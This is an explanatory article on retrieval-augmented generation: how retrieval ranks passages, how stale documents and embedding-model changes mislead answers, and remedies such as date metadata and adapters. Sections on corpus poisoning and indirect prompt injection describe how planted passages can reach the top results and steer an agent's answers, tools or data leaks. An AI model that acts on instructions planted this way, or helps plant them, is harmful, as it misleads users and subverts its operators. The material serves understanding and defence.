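# Semantic drift and retrieval manipulation in retrieval-augmented generation

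## What does a retrieval-augmented system do, and where can it be misled?

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a language model answers a question after receiving passages fetched from an outside collection. This collection, called the corpus, may be a company's files, a library of medical papers or the open web. Researchers at Facebook (now Meta) introduced the technique in 2020, according to *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Mu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a review of its security problems. A language model's own knowledge is limited to its training data, but RAG lets it use documents added to the corpus later. *PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024) lists Bing Search, Google's AI Overviews and Perplexity among the products that use RAG.

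The drawback of retrieval is that answers depend on text that the model's developer did not write and may never have seen. An answer can become wrong without any change to the model if someone plants a misleading page or an existing page goes out of date.

### One question, from the files to the answer

Suppose a shop runs an assistant that answers questions from its own documents, and a customer asks how long she has to return a laptop. Before she asked, software had already collected the documents and cut each one into passages, a step called chunking. Mu and colleagues describe a trade-off in passage length, since overlong passages scatter the model's attention and very short ones break up the meaning. Chunking can also strip away context. If a page opens with a notice that a newer policy has replaced it, only the first passage keeps that notice, and the later passages may enter the collection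 with no sign that they are outdated.

An embedding model then turns each passage into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text. The model is designed to give texts with similar meanings embeddings that are close together. The system stores the embeddings in an index, often a vector database, which is built to find nearby embeddings quickly.

When the question arrives, the system embeds it too, using the same model or a second model trained alongside it. The retriever, the component that scores passages against a query, compares the question's embedding with the stored ones and returns the k best passages (the top-k). *Probabilistic Relevance Decisions for Semantic Retrieval* (2026) explains that encoding questions and passages separately lets the system compute the passage embeddings once and reuse them, instead of running a model over every pair of question and passage.

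Many systems add a reranker, a second, slower model that reorders the retrieved passages before any reach the language model. The retriever might fetch fifty passages and the reranker might keep five. The reranker can move a good passage from fortieth place to second, but it cannot add a passage that the retriever didn't fetch.

Finally, the system puts the question and the remaining passages into one prompt, and the language model writes an answer from those passages and what it learned in training. If the passage in the prompt gives thirty days, the customer will most likely read "thirty days" in the answer.

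### How a passage gets its score

Two kinds of scoring are in common use, and Mu and colleagues describe hybrids of the two as the mainstream. The older kind matches words. Its standard formula is BM25 ("best matching 25"), which *Machine Assistant with Reliable Knowledge* (2025) gives in this common form, for a question Q made up of the words q₁ to qₘ and a document d:

$$\text{BM25}(Q,d)=\sum_{i=1}^{m}\text{IDF}(q_i)\,\frac{f(q_i,d)\,(k_1+1)}{f(q_i,d)+k_1\left(1-b+b\,\frac{|d|}{\text{avgdl}}\right)}$$

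Here f(qᵢ, d) is the number of times the word occurs in the document, |d| is the document's length and avgdl is the average length in the corpus. The constants k₁ and b are typically 1.5 and 0.75. The k₁ in this formula has nothing to do with the k in top-k. IDF, the inverse document frequency, makes rare words count for more. Its formula simplifies to:

$$\text{IDF}(q_i)=\log\frac{N+1}{n(q_i)+0.5}$$

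where N is the number of documents and n(qᵢ) the number that contain the word. In a corpus of 1,000, a word found in 10 documents gets a weight of about 4.56 (with natural logarithms), and a word found in half of them gets 0.69. Repetition pays less and less. In a document of average length, one occurrence multiplies the IDF by 1, two multiply it by 1.43 and ten by 2.17, and no number of occurrences can push the factor past 2.5. What BM25 cannot do is connect a question about "sending back a notebook computer" with a passage on "laptop returns", since the two share no words.

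Embedding retrieval handles that case. Its usual measure is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two embeddings. For a question embedding **q** and a passage embedding **p**, *Facts as First Class Objects* (2026) defines it in the standard way:

$$\cos(\mathbf{q},\mathbf{p})=\frac{\mathbf{q}\cdot\mathbf{p}}{\lVert\mathbf{q}\rVert\,\lVert\mathbf{p}\rVert}$$

The top line multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results (the dot product); the bottom line divides by the product of their lengths. Real embeddings have hundreds of entries or more, but two are enough to show the calculation. With **q** = (3, 4) and **p** = (4, 3), the dot product is 24, each length is 5, and the similarity is 24/25, or 0.96. Doubling **p** to (8, 6) leaves the similarity unchanged, because only direction counts. Some systems scale every embedding to length 1 beforehand, so the dot product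 alone gives the same number. *MIRAGE* (2026), a proposed defence against misinformation in RAG, notes this in its description of the retriever.

Now let the shop's corpus hold three passages, with k set to 2:

| Passage | Similarity to the question | In the top 2 before? | In the top 2 after? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current returns policy | 0.90 | yes | yes |
| Exceptions for opened boxes | 0.80 | yes | no |
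| Warranty terms | 0.50 | no | no |
| New arrival | 0.97 | (absent) | yes |

The new passage ranks first, the policy moves to second, and the passage on opened boxes drops out of the results. That passage is still correct and still scores 0.80, but the system retrieves only the top k passages. Even if the language model ignores the new passage, the customer no longer learns about the exception.

The new document in the example could be a better-written policy, an old FAQ copied from an archive, or a page planted by a fraudster. The system would score each of them the same way, because the score measures closeness of meaning and doesn't account for truth, date or author.

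*Fact or Facsimile?* (Wu, 2025) tested 12 public embedding models on a factuality benchmark and found that they mostly followed wording rather than truth. The models scored correct completions closer to the query than incorrect ones. But when GPT-4.1 paraphrased the correct completions to remove the wording cues while keeping them true, more than two-thirds of the models' previously correct choices became wrong.

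The result is starker when passages differ in date. *Causal Memory Policy* (2026) tested six embedding models on pairs made up of a current fact and a stale one that contradicts it. The models ranked the current fact higher in 45.7 to 55.7% of pairs, which is about chance, and the largest model was not the best. This is roughly what one should expect, because "returns within 30 days" and "returns within 14 days" are about nearly the same topic. The same paper also suggests that real similarity scores are much closer together than those in the table above. In tests of Mem0, a memory system for agents, 18 entries that were needed for an answer but never retrieved had similarities between about 0.45 and 0.60, yet their ranks ranged from 15th to 296th, in stores that held 291 entries on average. When scores are this close, a small change in score can move a passage many ranks.

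A reranker used to judge relevance more finely has much the same limitation, so information about the author has to come from somewhere else. *MIRAGE* adds a separate trust term based on the web address, with values of 0.90 for encyclopedias and wikis, 0.80 for government and academic sites, and 0.20 for forums. This term is secondary in its scoring, and agreement between several sources can outweigh it. But because the term depends on the address and not on who last edited the page, a maliciously edited Wikipedia page would still get the highest trust value. Zou and colleagues cite a conservative estimate that an attacker could maliciously edit 6.5% of Wikipedia's documents.

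### Who can write to the corpus

If the score ignores authorship, it matters a good deal who can get text into the collection. Zou and colleagues name Wikipedia editors, people who publish fake news or host malicious websites, and company insiders. The other rows below follow from how these systems usually work.

| Source | Who can write to it |
|---|---|
| Public web pages | Anyone who runs a site, or who can post on someone else's |
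| Wikis | On an open wiki, almost any visitor, until another editor reverts the change; on a company wiki, usually most of the staff |
| Shared drives | Everyone with edit rights, including contractors |
| Support tickets | Any customer who can open one |
| An agent's own memory | The agent, and indirectly the author of whatever the agent reads |
| The vector database itself | Administrators, and any program that holds a key with write access |

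Support tickets are probably the easiest to misjudge, because outsiders write them but they are stored in the company's systems and look like internal documents. A write to the vector database bypasses the original files, so inspecting those files would not reveal it.

An agent is a system in which a language model takes a series of actions, such as repeated searches, to complete a task. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep information between sessions, contrasts these agents with ordinary RAG, which reads a corpus but does not generally write to it. An agent that stores its own observations can poison its stored information by saving something from an untrustworthy page.

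### Four causes of misleading retrieval

The customer who asked about her laptop can get a wrong answer for at least four reasons, and they call for different repairs.

A retrieval system can work correctly and still return a passage that is no longer true. For example, a shop may shorten its return period from thirty days to fourteen while the old page stays in the index. A recent publication date doesn't guarantee that the information is current, because a new page can describe an expired policy. *From Ranked Documents to Reliable Contexts* (2026), a framework for AI search, addresses this problem by estimating the time that the content refers to.

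The embeddings or the corpus can also change, or stop matching the world, while the right passage sits there untouched and up to date. The shop might buy a competitor and import its 40,000 documents, some of which now outscore the policy. *Same Agent, Different Answers* (2026) studies this sort of effect by changing the corpus and leaving the model's weights alone. Embeddings can go stale by standing still, too. *Taxonomy of the Retrieval System Framework* (2026) gives the example of a retriever trained on 2018 data, which learns to place the query "current US president" near "Donald Trump" and keeps it there whatever happens afterwards. (That placement was wrong from January 2021 and became right again in January 2025, through no merit of the retriever.)

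An attacker can also plant or edit documents so that the system retrieves them and gives the answer the attacker wants, which is called corpus poisoning. To succeed, a planted passage has to reach the top-k results for the target question (the retrieval condition) and then lead the model to the attacker's answer (the generation condition).

Researchers usually report the outcome as an attack success rate (ASR), the share of target questions for which the system gives the attacker's chosen answer. If an attacker picks 50 questions and gets the desired answer on 45, the ASR is 90%. The ASR doesn't measure damage to answers on other questions, and readers can't interpret it without knowing how often the system would give the same wrong answers without an attack.

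Interpreting an ASR requires knowing what the attacker knew. A white-box attacker knows the retriever's parameters, while a black-box attacker does not. In the setting of Zou and colleagues, neither attacker can read the corpus or query the language model, and the black-box attacker also cannot query the retriever. The white-box case is realistic because many systems use a retriever that anyone can download. Zou and colleagues give the example of ChatRTX, a RAG application from NVIDIA whose default retriever is public.

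The remaining cause is a steered query, whose wording favors some documents over others. This can happen even when every document is current and honest. For example, someone who asks for evidence that coffee harms the heart will tend to get passages about harm, because those are closest to the wording of the question. The person asking may steer the query without noticing, or someone else may have supplied the wording.

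"Semantic drift" is a common label for such problems, but its meaning varies. *Know When To Stop* (2024) uses it for generated text that begins with correct facts and slides into false ones. *Characterizing and Measuring Linguistic Dataset Drift* (2023) applies it to any divergence in meaning between two samples of text. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) uses it mainly for the distortion that builds up when an agent repeatedly summarises its own notes. *SoK* (Mishra, Niroula and colleagues, 2026), a survey of RAG systems run by agents, uses it for a query that moves away from what the user wanted as the agent keeps rewording it.

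Here semantic drift means gradual change in facts, documents, embeddings or queries that happens without an attacker and makes retrieval return material that no longer fits the question. This includes Mishra and colleagues' wandering query, as well as garbled notes once an agent retrieves them. It excludes text that gets less accurate as it grows longer, since that can happen without retrieval. It also excludes poisoning, however slowly the attacker works.

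### False facts and hidden instructions

A planted passage can manipulate the system in two ways. It can state something false, for example that the shop accepts returns for a year, or it can contain an instruction that the language model may follow as though it came from the user or the developer. The second technique is prompt injection, called indirect when the instruction arrives inside a document, as it does here. It can cause more than a wrong answer. Mishra and colleagues warn that injected instructions can alter an agent's plan, trigger tools that nobody meant it to use, or leak information.

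The literature does not always separate prompt injection from data poisoning. In their section on prompt injection, Mishra and colleagues cite a 90% success rate from five malicious documents, which matches the headline result of Zou and colleagues' *PoisonedRAG*. But Zou and colleagues distinguish their attack, which relies on retrievable text with misleading content, from prompt injection. Mu and colleagues also list data poisoning separately from what they call indirect attacks, in which outside data carries a prompt injection or similar payload.

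The difference affects which defenses can work. Zou and colleagues cite earlier work in which detectors caught injected instructions with few false alarms. However well these detectors hold up against newer attacks, they look for instructions, and a sentence that gives the wrong return period contains none and reads like the rest of the policy. False content of this kind, whether planted or out of date, is the main subject here.

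Language models can use a false statement even when they are able to recognise it as false. Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, tested twelve models on problems where an outside source supplies a candidate answer. In separate trials, they measured whether a model could judge the candidate correctly and whether the model used it. On one family of logic problems, models that had correctly rejected a wrong candidate still adopted it 93 to 100% of the time. These percentages should not be applied directly to RAG, because the models were given reasoning problems with a single proposed answer, a situation that is easier to exploit than a prompt with one false passage among several true ones. But the results do count against assuming that a model will ignore a false passage it can recognise.

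## What happens when the stored documents go out of date?

Suppose a company extends a policy deadline from 30 days to 60 but leaves the old page in the index. Xu (2026) uses this case in *Self-Aware Vector Embeddings for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* to show a limit of similarity search. A question about the deadline has nearly the same cosine similarity to both versions, because the person asking doesn't know the right number and so can't include it in the question.

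Similarity is also a poor way to find and remove stored passages that a new one contradicts, because changing a number is a smaller edit than rephrasing a sentence. In *Temporal Validity in Retrieval Memory*, Yadav (2026) found an average similarity of 0.812 for 22 pairs of contradictory statements and 0.800 for 32 pairs that said the same thing in different words. The sample is small, and the paper is a vendor's own draft written to present a memory product called MemStrata, but the result is consistent with the near-chance rankings in *Causal Memory Policy*.

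### One outdated document against a correct answer

An outdated passage in the top-k does harm only if it changes the answer. In *Stale-Document Poisoning*, Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026) tested how often this happens, using 317 cases in which official guidance had been right and then changed: 87 in medicine, 100 in law, 60 in software and 70 in platform policy. The US Supreme Court's 2024 decision to overrule *Chevron*, which ended four decades of judicial deference to federal agencies, is a change of this kind. Nobody forged anything in these cases, so the problem is separate from deliberate poisoning despite the similar name.

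For each case, Ahmed and colleagues prepared two short texts from dated official sources, one with the current recommendation and one with the old. They asked each model the question with no document, then asked it again with the old text in the prompt. Their measure of poisoning for a model m is:

$$P_m=\frac{1}{|E_m|}\sum_{i\in E_m}\mathbb{1}\left[\hat{y}_m(q_i,d_i)\neq y_i^*\right]$$

Here Eₘ is the set of questions that the model answered correctly without a document, and |Eₘ| is the number of questions in that set. For each of these questions qᵢ, the model receives the outdated document dᵢ and gives the answer ŷₘ. The bracket equals 1 if that answer differs from the current correct answer yᵢ*, and 0 otherwise. If a model answers 50 questions correctly without a document, then gets 20 of them wrong when given the outdated documents, its Pₘ is 0.40.

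The restriction to Eₘ matters because the models themselves are out of date. Without any document, the twelve models in the study correctly answered between 61% and 90% of the recent medical questions, compared with at least 88% of those about changes that were years old. Counting all errors would therefore attribute to retrieval mistakes that the models make anyway. Pₘ also differs from an attack success rate because it counts every answer that isn't the current one, including unclear answers. In practice this makes little difference. In one set of runs, 33 of one model's 36 failures and 32 of another's 35 were exactly the old recommendation.

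In the most realistic test, a neutral prompt gave the old text and its year without comment. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, lost 30% of its correct answers, and Qwen2.5-7B, a similar model from Alibaba, lost 37%. When the prompt also told the models to follow the document if it conflicted with what they knew, the losses rose to 66% and 75%. This instruction made 19 more of each model's answers wrong and corrected none. The percentages are based on 53 medical questions for Llama and 51 for Qwen.

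Developers have reason to write such an instruction, because they want answers to come from the company's documents. It works well when the documents are current. Given the up-to-date text for all 87 medical questions, the Llama and Qwen models in the study answered at least 86 correctly, and no previously correct answer became wrong. So the harm from the old texts came from their recommendations, which the models followed with the same readiness that makes retrieval useful.

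A false claim to be current can do harm by itself. Labelling the old text as the most current documentation, without telling the model to follow it, raised Qwen's losses from 37% to 61%, but Llama's only from 30% to 34%.

The next table gives the losses by field, all with the instruction to follow the document.

| Model | Medicine | Law | Software | Platform policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 76% | 62% | 35% | 54% |
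| Qwen2.5-72B | 85% | 61% | 25% | 41% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 66% | 20% | 29% | 42% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 91% | 35% | 17% | 41% |

Larger models are not dependably better protected. The 70-billion-parameter Llama did best of the four on software and worst on medicine. Better knowledge doesn't dependably protect a model either, at least in medicine, where GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model from April 2026, lost 74 of its 83 correct answers. This is probably because it was told to follow the document, the standard instruction in the study's behavioural tests. GPT-5.5 also lost 12 of 46 correct answers on law, 2 of 18 on software and 2 of 15 on platform policy, but these samples are too small to support firm conclusions.

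These rates are limited evidence about a working system, for two reasons. The texts were about a line long, with a year and a recommendation, whereas a real guideline contains reasons, exceptions and often a notice of replacement. The prompt also held only the outdated text, while a real system's top-k results may well include the current page. The grading looks sound by comparison, since an automatic judge matched the final human labels on 92.5% of 200 answers, though on only 84% of those about platform policy.

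### Publication dates and end dates

Ahmed and colleagues tested whether models could work out from the date that a document no longer applies. They used 50 changes for which official sources show when the old guidance stopped applying. They gave each model the same old text twice, once with an evaluation date when the guidance was still in force and once with a later date when it wasn't. The question, the two answer options and the instructions stayed the same. A model that handles this correctly chooses the old answer for the earlier date and the current answer for the later one.

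Their score is the share of old answers while the guidance was in force minus the share after it ended:

$$G_m=R_m(1)-R_m(0)$$

Rₘ(1) is the rate of old answers at the earlier date, and Rₘ(0) is the rate at the later one. A score of 1 means the model switched every time, and 0 means the date had no net effect. In two other versions of the test, the prompt also stated when the guidance stopped applying, either in a sentence or a small table.

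| Model | Dates only | End date in a sentence | End date in a table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.06 | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.04 | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.12 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.14 | 0.94 | 1.00 |

Even the large models switched answers in only 6 or 7 of the 50 cases when given dates alone, compared with 47 to 50 when given a stated end date. A further experiment suggests that the evaluation date itself caused the switch. In 20 cases per large model, the researchers copied the model's internal state at the evaluation date from one version of the prompt into the other, and most of the preference between the two answers moved with it. Doing the same at the document's own date had almost no effect.

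Ahmed and colleagues read the first column as a failure to use temporal information. That seems a little harsh, because a guideline from 2015 may still hold in 2026 or may have lapsed within a year, and if nothing in the prompt mentions a change, the model can only have learned of it in training. The practical lesson is still that a publication date doesn't show when a rule ended, but a large model can apply an end date if someone supplies one.

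Asking the model to warn that a document is outdated is less promising. In separate trials, Llama-8B labelled all 87 outdated medical texts as superseded, but it also gave that label to 39 of the 87 current ones. Qwen-7B called most of the outdated texts uncertain. Both models still gave wrong answers to most of the questions where they had raised a warning, at least when the prompt told them to follow the document. Kawada and Kellis found much the same on logic problems.

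### When the current page is there too

In *HoH*, Ouyang, Pan and colleagues (2025) studied the more ordinary case where the corpus holds both current and outdated versions. They compared monthly snapshots of Wikipedia from June to November 2024, extracted the sentences whose facts had changed, and had language models write questions, each with a current and an outdated answer. This produced 96,124 questions and 219,463 documents, and they tested on a sample of 10,000 questions.

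The table shows how often at least one current or outdated text reached the top 5. The BM25 rows count whole documents, and the other rows count passages.

| Retriever | Current text in top 5 | Outdated text in top 5 |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 (word matching) | 87% | 88% |
| BM25 with a penalty for age | 70% | 50% |
| BGE-Base embeddings | 70% | 53% |
| BGE-M3 embeddings | 73% | 55% |
| BGE-M3 with a reranker | 78% | 57% |

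Plain word matching retrieved the outdated version slightly more often than the current one. Using a better embedding model or adding a reranker retrieved both versions more often.

Ouyang and colleagues scored each correct answer as 1, each admission of not knowing as 0 and each wrong answer as −1. Llama-3.1-70B scored 88.0% when given one correct passage and six useless passages on a similar topic. Replacing one of the useless passages with an outdated one cut the score to 63.9%. The same replacement took Llama-3.1-8B from 80.9% to 49.2% and Qwen2.5-7B from 70.2% to 33.4%. By contrast, increasing the number of useless passages from two to six lowered Llama-3.1-70B's score by less than one point. Unlike irrelevant text, outdated text gives the model a rival answer to choose.

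The models had the information they needed to answer correctly. The prompts gave the current date, each document's last-modified date, and an instruction to prefer the newest information. They also included the current passage, so picking the newer of the two versions would have produced the right answer. The models often failed to do so, and the order of the passages affected two of them in opposite ways. With one outdated and five useless passages in the prompt, Llama-70B scored 75.1% when the newest came first and 51.2% when it came last. Qwen-7B scored 44.0% with the newest last and −2.8% with the newest first, where the negative score means it gave more wrong answers than right ones.

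The models in *HoH* date from 2024. Later models with web search do better but still make mistakes. Hu, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge*, tested newer systems on questions about fast-changing facts. GPT-5.4 was the most accurate at 70.1%, followed by Gemini 3.1 Pro at 64.6%. To find out why these two failed, the researchers reran questions with only the correct pages, then put the other search results back. The main cause was distraction by conflicting pages, which led the models to get questions wrong that they had answered correctly from the right pages alone. The accuracy figures aren't estimates for everyday use, because part of the test consists of questions that their writers refined until leading models failed.

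### Change in a corpus without loss of answers

A corpus can change a great deal and still support the answers people need. In *Still Fresh?*, Kuissi, Subrahmanyan and colleagues (2026) took 203 questions that programmers had asked about LangChain, a toolkit for building applications on language models. They searched ten code repositories as they stood in October 2024 and again in October 2025. Over that year, the main LangChain repository shrank from 11,037 documents to 3,628.

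They had already broken the accepted answers into 640 key facts, and a language model judged whether any document supported each one. In the 2025 snapshot, all but one fact still had support, so 202 of the 203 questions remained fully answerable. However, the main LangChain repository supplied only 24.8% of the relevant documents in 2025, down from 50.9% in 2024, while related projects such as LlamaIndex supplied more. The ranking of retrieval systems from best to worst stayed similar, with a Kendall correlation of 0.978 on one measure (1 means an identical order) and 0.692 on the least stable one.

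This is good evidence that not every change in a collection is decay. A company that deletes or moves two-thirds of a manual may lose little if other documents overlap with it. But the test can't show that the answers are still right. The key facts came from answers written in 2023 and 2024, so if a recommended method has since become obsolete but some page still describes it, the test counts the method as supported. Such a page would mislead the models in the study by Ahmed and colleagues. *Still Fresh?* also covers only one field, where several projects document the same functions, while a company's returns policy usually has no such duplicates.

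### Ranking by date

The simplest remedy is to give newer documents a higher score. Ahmed and colleagues tried this with a reranker that scores a document d for a question q as follows:

$$\text{score}=\frac{\cos(\mathbf{q},\mathbf{d})+r}{2}+\frac{u}{10}$$

The recency term r runs from 0 for the oldest year in the index to 1 for the newest, and u is 1 if the document explicitly mentions supersession and 0 otherwise. In an index that runs from 2004 to 2024, a document from 2024 gets a recency of 1 and one from 2014 gets 0.5. That difference changes the score as much as a 0.50 gap in cosine similarity, which is more than enough to reverse most rankings.

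For each question, the reranker chose from one current and two outdated documents. When the dates were correct, it cut poisoning by 4.6 to 10.0 percentage points across two models, in medicine and law. The gain was real but modest, since 53% to 61% of the previously correct answers still went wrong. Without dates, three of the four results improved by 1 to 4 points and one got slightly worse, but all of these changes could be due to chance. With wrong dates, the reranker never selected the current document.

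A page can easily end up with the wrong date. If a website moves to new software and stamps every page with the day of the move, an expired policy looks new. Hu and colleagues therefore include republished old content among their test cases. They also include newer pages that answer a slightly different question. For example, someone who asks which person has won the Grammy for Album of the Year most often may get a recent page about the most wins by a performing artist, when the record belongs to a sound engineer. A rule that favors the newest page picks the wrong one. Hu and colleagues criticise *HoH* because nearly all its misleading documents are older than the correct ones, so a system could score well just by taking the latest.

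Favoring new documents also penalizes old ones that are still correct. In *HoH*, penalizing older documents cut the share of searches that returned an outdated document from 88% to 50%, but the share that returned the current one also fell, from 87% to 70%. Xu's experiment shows a similar drawback. On 60 questions about the latest version of a synthetic policy, adding a time score to similarity reduced the number of outdated top results from 21 to 4, but correct ones rose only from 30 to 36. The other 20 top results were wrong in some other way. Xu had planted recent rumors with false values in this corpus, and favoring new text would tend to rank them higher.

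### Recording when a rule applies

Ahmed and colleagues recommend storing the dates when a rule takes effect and ends, along with what replaces it. A retriever can then exclude an expired passage however well it matches the question, and keep an old one that is still in force. Xu's system stores such dates but also lowers a valid rule's time score as it ages, which partly undermines the benefit of storing them. With the default settings, that score halves every 30 days and after about 130 days drops below the fixed 0.05 that an expired rule receives.

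*VersionRAG* (Huwiler, Stockinger and Fürst, 2025) builds a graph for documents with numbered versions. The graph links each document to its versions, each version to its passages, and successive versions to a list of what changed between them. A language model first classifies each question as being about the content of a version, the list of versions or a change. If the question names a version, the system searches only that version's passages.

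In a test of 100 questions about 34 files of software documentation, with DeepSeek-R1 70B as the language model, VersionRAG answered 90% correctly. Ordinary RAG answered 58% correctly, and GraphRAG, which links related concepts but doesn't track versions, answered 64%. On the 20 questions about the content of a particular version, VersionRAG got all of them right and ordinary RAG got 55%. Questions about changes that no changelog mentioned were harder, and VersionRAG answered 6 of those 10 correctly. The method depends on the language model that reads the documents and sorts the questions. With the much smaller Llama 3 8B, VersionRAG's overall lead shrank to 55% against 47%.

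These questions suit the method because many of them specify a version. But a customer who asks how long she has to return a laptop doesn't mention which version of the policy she means. The system has to default to the version now in force, which may not be the latest in the index if the company publishes changes in advance, so a version graph still needs effective dates.

Yadav's MemStrata retires old facts when new ones replace them. It breaks a statement into a subject, a relation and a value, such as "the service", "runs on port" and "8000". If a later statement has the same subject and relation but the value 8080, the system marks the earlier one as invalid and leaves it out of future searches. It keeps the old record so an administrator can see what the system previously held. The rule doesn't use a similarity threshold, so it avoids the problem of telling contradictions from restatements.

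According to the vendor's draft, ordinary RAG gave the outdated value on 15 to 40% of questions when it had to answer, and MemStrata did so on 0 to 3%. There are good reasons to doubt that these results would hold elsewhere. Each of the four test sets had only 20 to 30 questions, all made from templates in which a single value changes, and one small model generated all the answers. The ordinary RAG system had no dates or labels, so it had little way to identify the current value. On messier text, the share of statements that MemStrata could break up correctly fell from about 97% to about 44%, and this rule can't retire a fact that the system can't break up.

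Yadav's tests also use the order in which documents arrive as the order of events. If a company later imports an archive of old policies, a system that works this way would replace the current rules with the old ones. Anyone able to insert a matching sentence could cause the same error on purpose.

### Refreshing the copies

Many systems answer from copies of their sources, and a copy can be out of date even when the original is correct. In *ChurnBench*, Singh, Priyam and Bhowmick (2026) simulated a company whose staff, software licenses, prices and contracts change from day to day. They logged every change, so they could work out the right answer for any moment. They call an answer a freshness error if it is wrong now but was right when the system last copied the data. A wrong answer that was never right is a reasoning error, which a better refresh schedule can't fix.

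The system copied staff and license data every day, prices every seven days and contract terms every thirty. Twenty-eight days after the copies were first built, it made 4 freshness errors on 180 questions, compared with 45 when the schedule was switched off. After one day it made 7 either way, since little had yet changed. The age of the index is therefore a poor indicator of staleness in a system that keeps refreshing its copies.

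The errors came from data that changed quickly relative to how often it was refreshed. Singh and colleagues describe the risk as the product of the refresh interval and the rate of change. As a rough estimate, if changes occur at random at a steady rate, a contract that changes once a year on average and is refreshed every thirty days has about an 8% chance of being out of date just before its next refresh. A price that changes weekly on average has about a 13% chance even with a daily refresh. In the simulation, all 4 errors at 28 days concerned prices, while the contract data, which was 29 days old, caused none.

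The study used synthetic data and a single model, so its error counts won't carry over to a real company, though the arithmetic behind them should. Refreshing only makes the copy match the source, so if nobody has corrected the source, each scheduled refresh fetches the old rule again. For a page in a vector index, refreshing means recomputing its embedding, which is safe as long as the embedding model hasn't changed.

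## What happens when the embeddings or the mix of documents change?

When a company replaces its embedding model, the vectors already in the index cannot be meaningfully compared with the new model's vectors for users' questions. Each model learns its own arrangement of texts during training, so the tenth number in one model's embedding has no connection with the tenth number in another's.

Embeddings of two numbers, drawn as directions in a plane, show what goes wrong. The old model places the shop's returns policy at 0°, its warranty terms at 60° and a question about returns at 10°. The new model is exactly as good, but it turns every text by 50°. The result depends on which texts the company has re-encoded:

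| Re-encoded with the new model | Question | Policy | Warranty | Similarity to policy | Similarity to warranty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10° | 0° | 60° | 0.98 | 0.64 |
| Question only | 60° | 0° | 60° | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Question and warranty | 60° | 0° | 110° | 0.50 | 0.64 |
| Everything | 60° | 50° | 110° | 0.98 | 0.64 |

If only the question is re-encoded, its embedding exactly matches that of the warranty terms. Retrieval also fails when an upgrade is half finished, as the third row shows, and it can fail when staff add new documents with the new model but leave the old ones unchanged.

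A database will normally reject a vector of the wrong length, but if the two models produce vectors of equal length, it will still compute similarities without raising an error. In the example, the top score rises from 0.98 to 1.00, so a check for low scores would miss the fault.

### Re-embedding the corpus

The cleanest fix is to encode every passage with the new model, build a second index from the results, and then switch to the new index and the new question encoder at the same time. Until then, the old model can keep encoding questions for the old index.

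Vejendla (2025), in *Drift-Adapter*, estimates that re-embedding a million items takes half an hour to an hour on one A100 graphics processor, and a billion items three to six weeks. Elsewhere the same paper gives about 100 hours for a million items, so these are rough guesses. The company must also rebuild the index. Hu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *HAKES*, a vector database design, explain that the popular graph-based indexes take a lot of computation to build because they link each vector to its near neighbors. For a company with a few hundred thousand passages, the whole job is probably small enough that a more complicated method isn't worth the trouble.

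### Mapping new questions into the old space

When a collection is very large, or a provider withdraws the old model before the new index is ready, operators can instead convert each new question vector into the old model's arrangement. In the plane, this means rotating the question vector back by 50°.

Vejendla's adapters learn the conversion from a sample of documents, 20,000 in the main tests. Each document j has an old embedding **a**ⱼ and a new one **b**ⱼ, and training looks for the function g that minimises the average squared error:

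$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\lVert g(\mathbf{b}_j)-\mathbf{a}_j\rVert^2$$

The paper compares three forms of g. Orthogonal Procrustes allows only rotations and reflections, g(**x**) = R**x**, and has an exact solution. If A and B hold the old and new embeddings as columns, a singular value decomposition splits ABᵀ into UΣVᵀ, and the best R is UVᵀ. The low-rank affine adapter, g(**x**) = UVᵀ**x** + **t**, can also stretch and shift the space. Its U and V are different matrices, each with 64 columns, that are learned in training. The third adapter is a small neural network that adds a correction to **x**, so it can also bend the space.

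The next table gives the share of the new model's own ten nearest items that each search recovered, relative to re-embedding everything.

| Data and change of model | No adapter | Procrustes | Low-rank affine | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News, MiniLM to MPNet | 65% | 97% | 98% | 99% |
| Encyclopedia entries, same change | 59% | 97% | 98% | 99% |
| Short emotional texts, same change | 72% | 95% | 97% | 98% |
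| Images, small to large CLIP | 64% | 94% | 96% | 98% |
| News, GloVe to MPNet | 21% | 59% | 63% | 72% |

GloVe is a much older model that averages fixed word vectors. The last row therefore suggests that adapters work well for upgrades between related models but poorly between very different ones.

The high figures deserve some suspicion. A perfect adapter would reproduce the old model's vector for the question, so the search would return the old model's results. For those to match 99% of the new model's top ten, the two models would have to return nearly the same results, which leaves little reason to upgrade. The set-up is also odd, since the paper reports a million news items sampled from a public training set that contains 120,000. The method is standard mathematics and should work as a stopgap, but a company would need to measure the recall on its own documents. It also shouldn't expect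 the full benefit of the new model while the old document vectors remain.

A single mapping can also fail when the new model shifts some kinds of documents more than others. If it turns policies by 80° and support tickets by 20°, a compromise rotation of 50° leaves the returns question at 40°, closer to the warranty terms at 60° than to the policy at 0°. Vejendla tested this on a database of 500,000 items, applying a simple transformation to half the categories and a more complicated warp to the rest. One neural adapter recovered 85% of the right neighbors. Using a separate adapter for each half recovered 94%, but the experiment chose between them using category labels, and real questions don't usually come with one. Even in the ordinary news test, the failures clustered around rare names and items on the border between two topics. Average recall could therefore be 99% even if recall for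 questions about one obscure product had fallen seriously.

### Small updates to the same model

Companies also keep training their existing model, which changes the embeddings less. In *Query Drift Compensation*, Goswami, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained one model on five question collections in turn. They embedded each collection's documents once, just after training on that collection, but used the latest version of the model to embed all questions.

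Their correction is a subtraction. After each round of training, they encode that round's questions with the old and new versions and average the difference:

$$\Delta=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(f_{\text{new}}(q_i)-f_{\text{old}}(q_i)\right)$$

To search documents indexed before the update, the system encodes the question with the new version and subtracts Δ. After several updates, it subtracts the sum of the differences from each update since those documents entered the index. This requires no old questions and no re-embedding, but the system must know which collection a question is meant for.

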